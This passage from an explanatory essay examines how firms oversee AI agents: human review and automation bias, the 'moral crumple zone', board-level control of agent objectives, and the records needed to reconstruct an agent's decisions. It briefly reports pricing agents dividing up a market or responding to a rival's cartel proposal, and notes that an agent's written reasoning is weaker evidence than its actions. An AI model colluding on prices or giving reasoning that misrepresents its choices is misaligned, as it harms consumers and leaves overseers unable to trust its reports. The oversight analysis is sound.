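Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a 2022 experiment, found that delegation encouraged cooperation in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. The form of the instruction probably matters more than delegation itself. A board that tells an agent only to make a profit has effectively told it to put profit above everything else, without any director having to specify a dishonest act.

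### What human approval adds

Many firms respond to these risks by having a person approve the software's decisions. The hotel managers and landlords described earlier accepted most price recommendations, but that does not show they missed errors, because the recommendations may have been good. Experiments in which researchers plant errors are a better test of whether reviewers catch them.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they were told came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 45% of the time.

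*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A buyer who has known a supplier for years may therefore add a lot to an agent's decision about the contract, while a clerk who checks thousands of forecasts probably adds little. If an agent makes 5,000 price changes a day, a person reviewing each for ten seconds would need almost 14 hours.

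A reviewer who cannot catch errors can still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

Sharma advises boards to govern the objective instead of checking each action. Only high-stakes actions would need human approval, and a named executive would answer for what the agent does. This is a much better use of directors' time, since they can read a one-page instruction but not a million prices. But harmless-looking instructions can lead agents to divide up a market, as Jain and Kiran found, so directors would also need to see how the agent behaves in simulations, including ones where a rival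 proposes a cartel.

### Records that would let an outsider reconstruct a decision

Sharma also suggests a drill in which managers defend one of an agent's decisions as if a court had demanded an explanation. They would need records like these to defend a decision by the retailer's price-fixing agent.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What goal did the agent have? | Every version of its instructions, with the date and the name of the person who approved it |
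| What could it do? | Its tools, credentials, price limits and permitted contacts |
| What information did it have? | The prices, messages and notes in its context when it chose |
| Which system made the choice? | The model version, its settings and any extra training |
| Did anyone check it? | What the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the reviewer changed |
| What followed? | The agent's messages, the prices it set, rivals' responses and complaints |

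The company has to save these records when the agent makes the decision, because a language model may later give a different answer to the same prompt. The messages and prices are better evidence than the agent's written reasoning, given what Riemer and colleagues found. Investigators may have to collect the records from several places, because they can be split among the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems, according to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence.

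A firm that expects a lawsuit may prefer not to keep such records, just as a board may prefer not to ask for them. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as hiring software, but it does not class ordinary retail pricing as high-risk.
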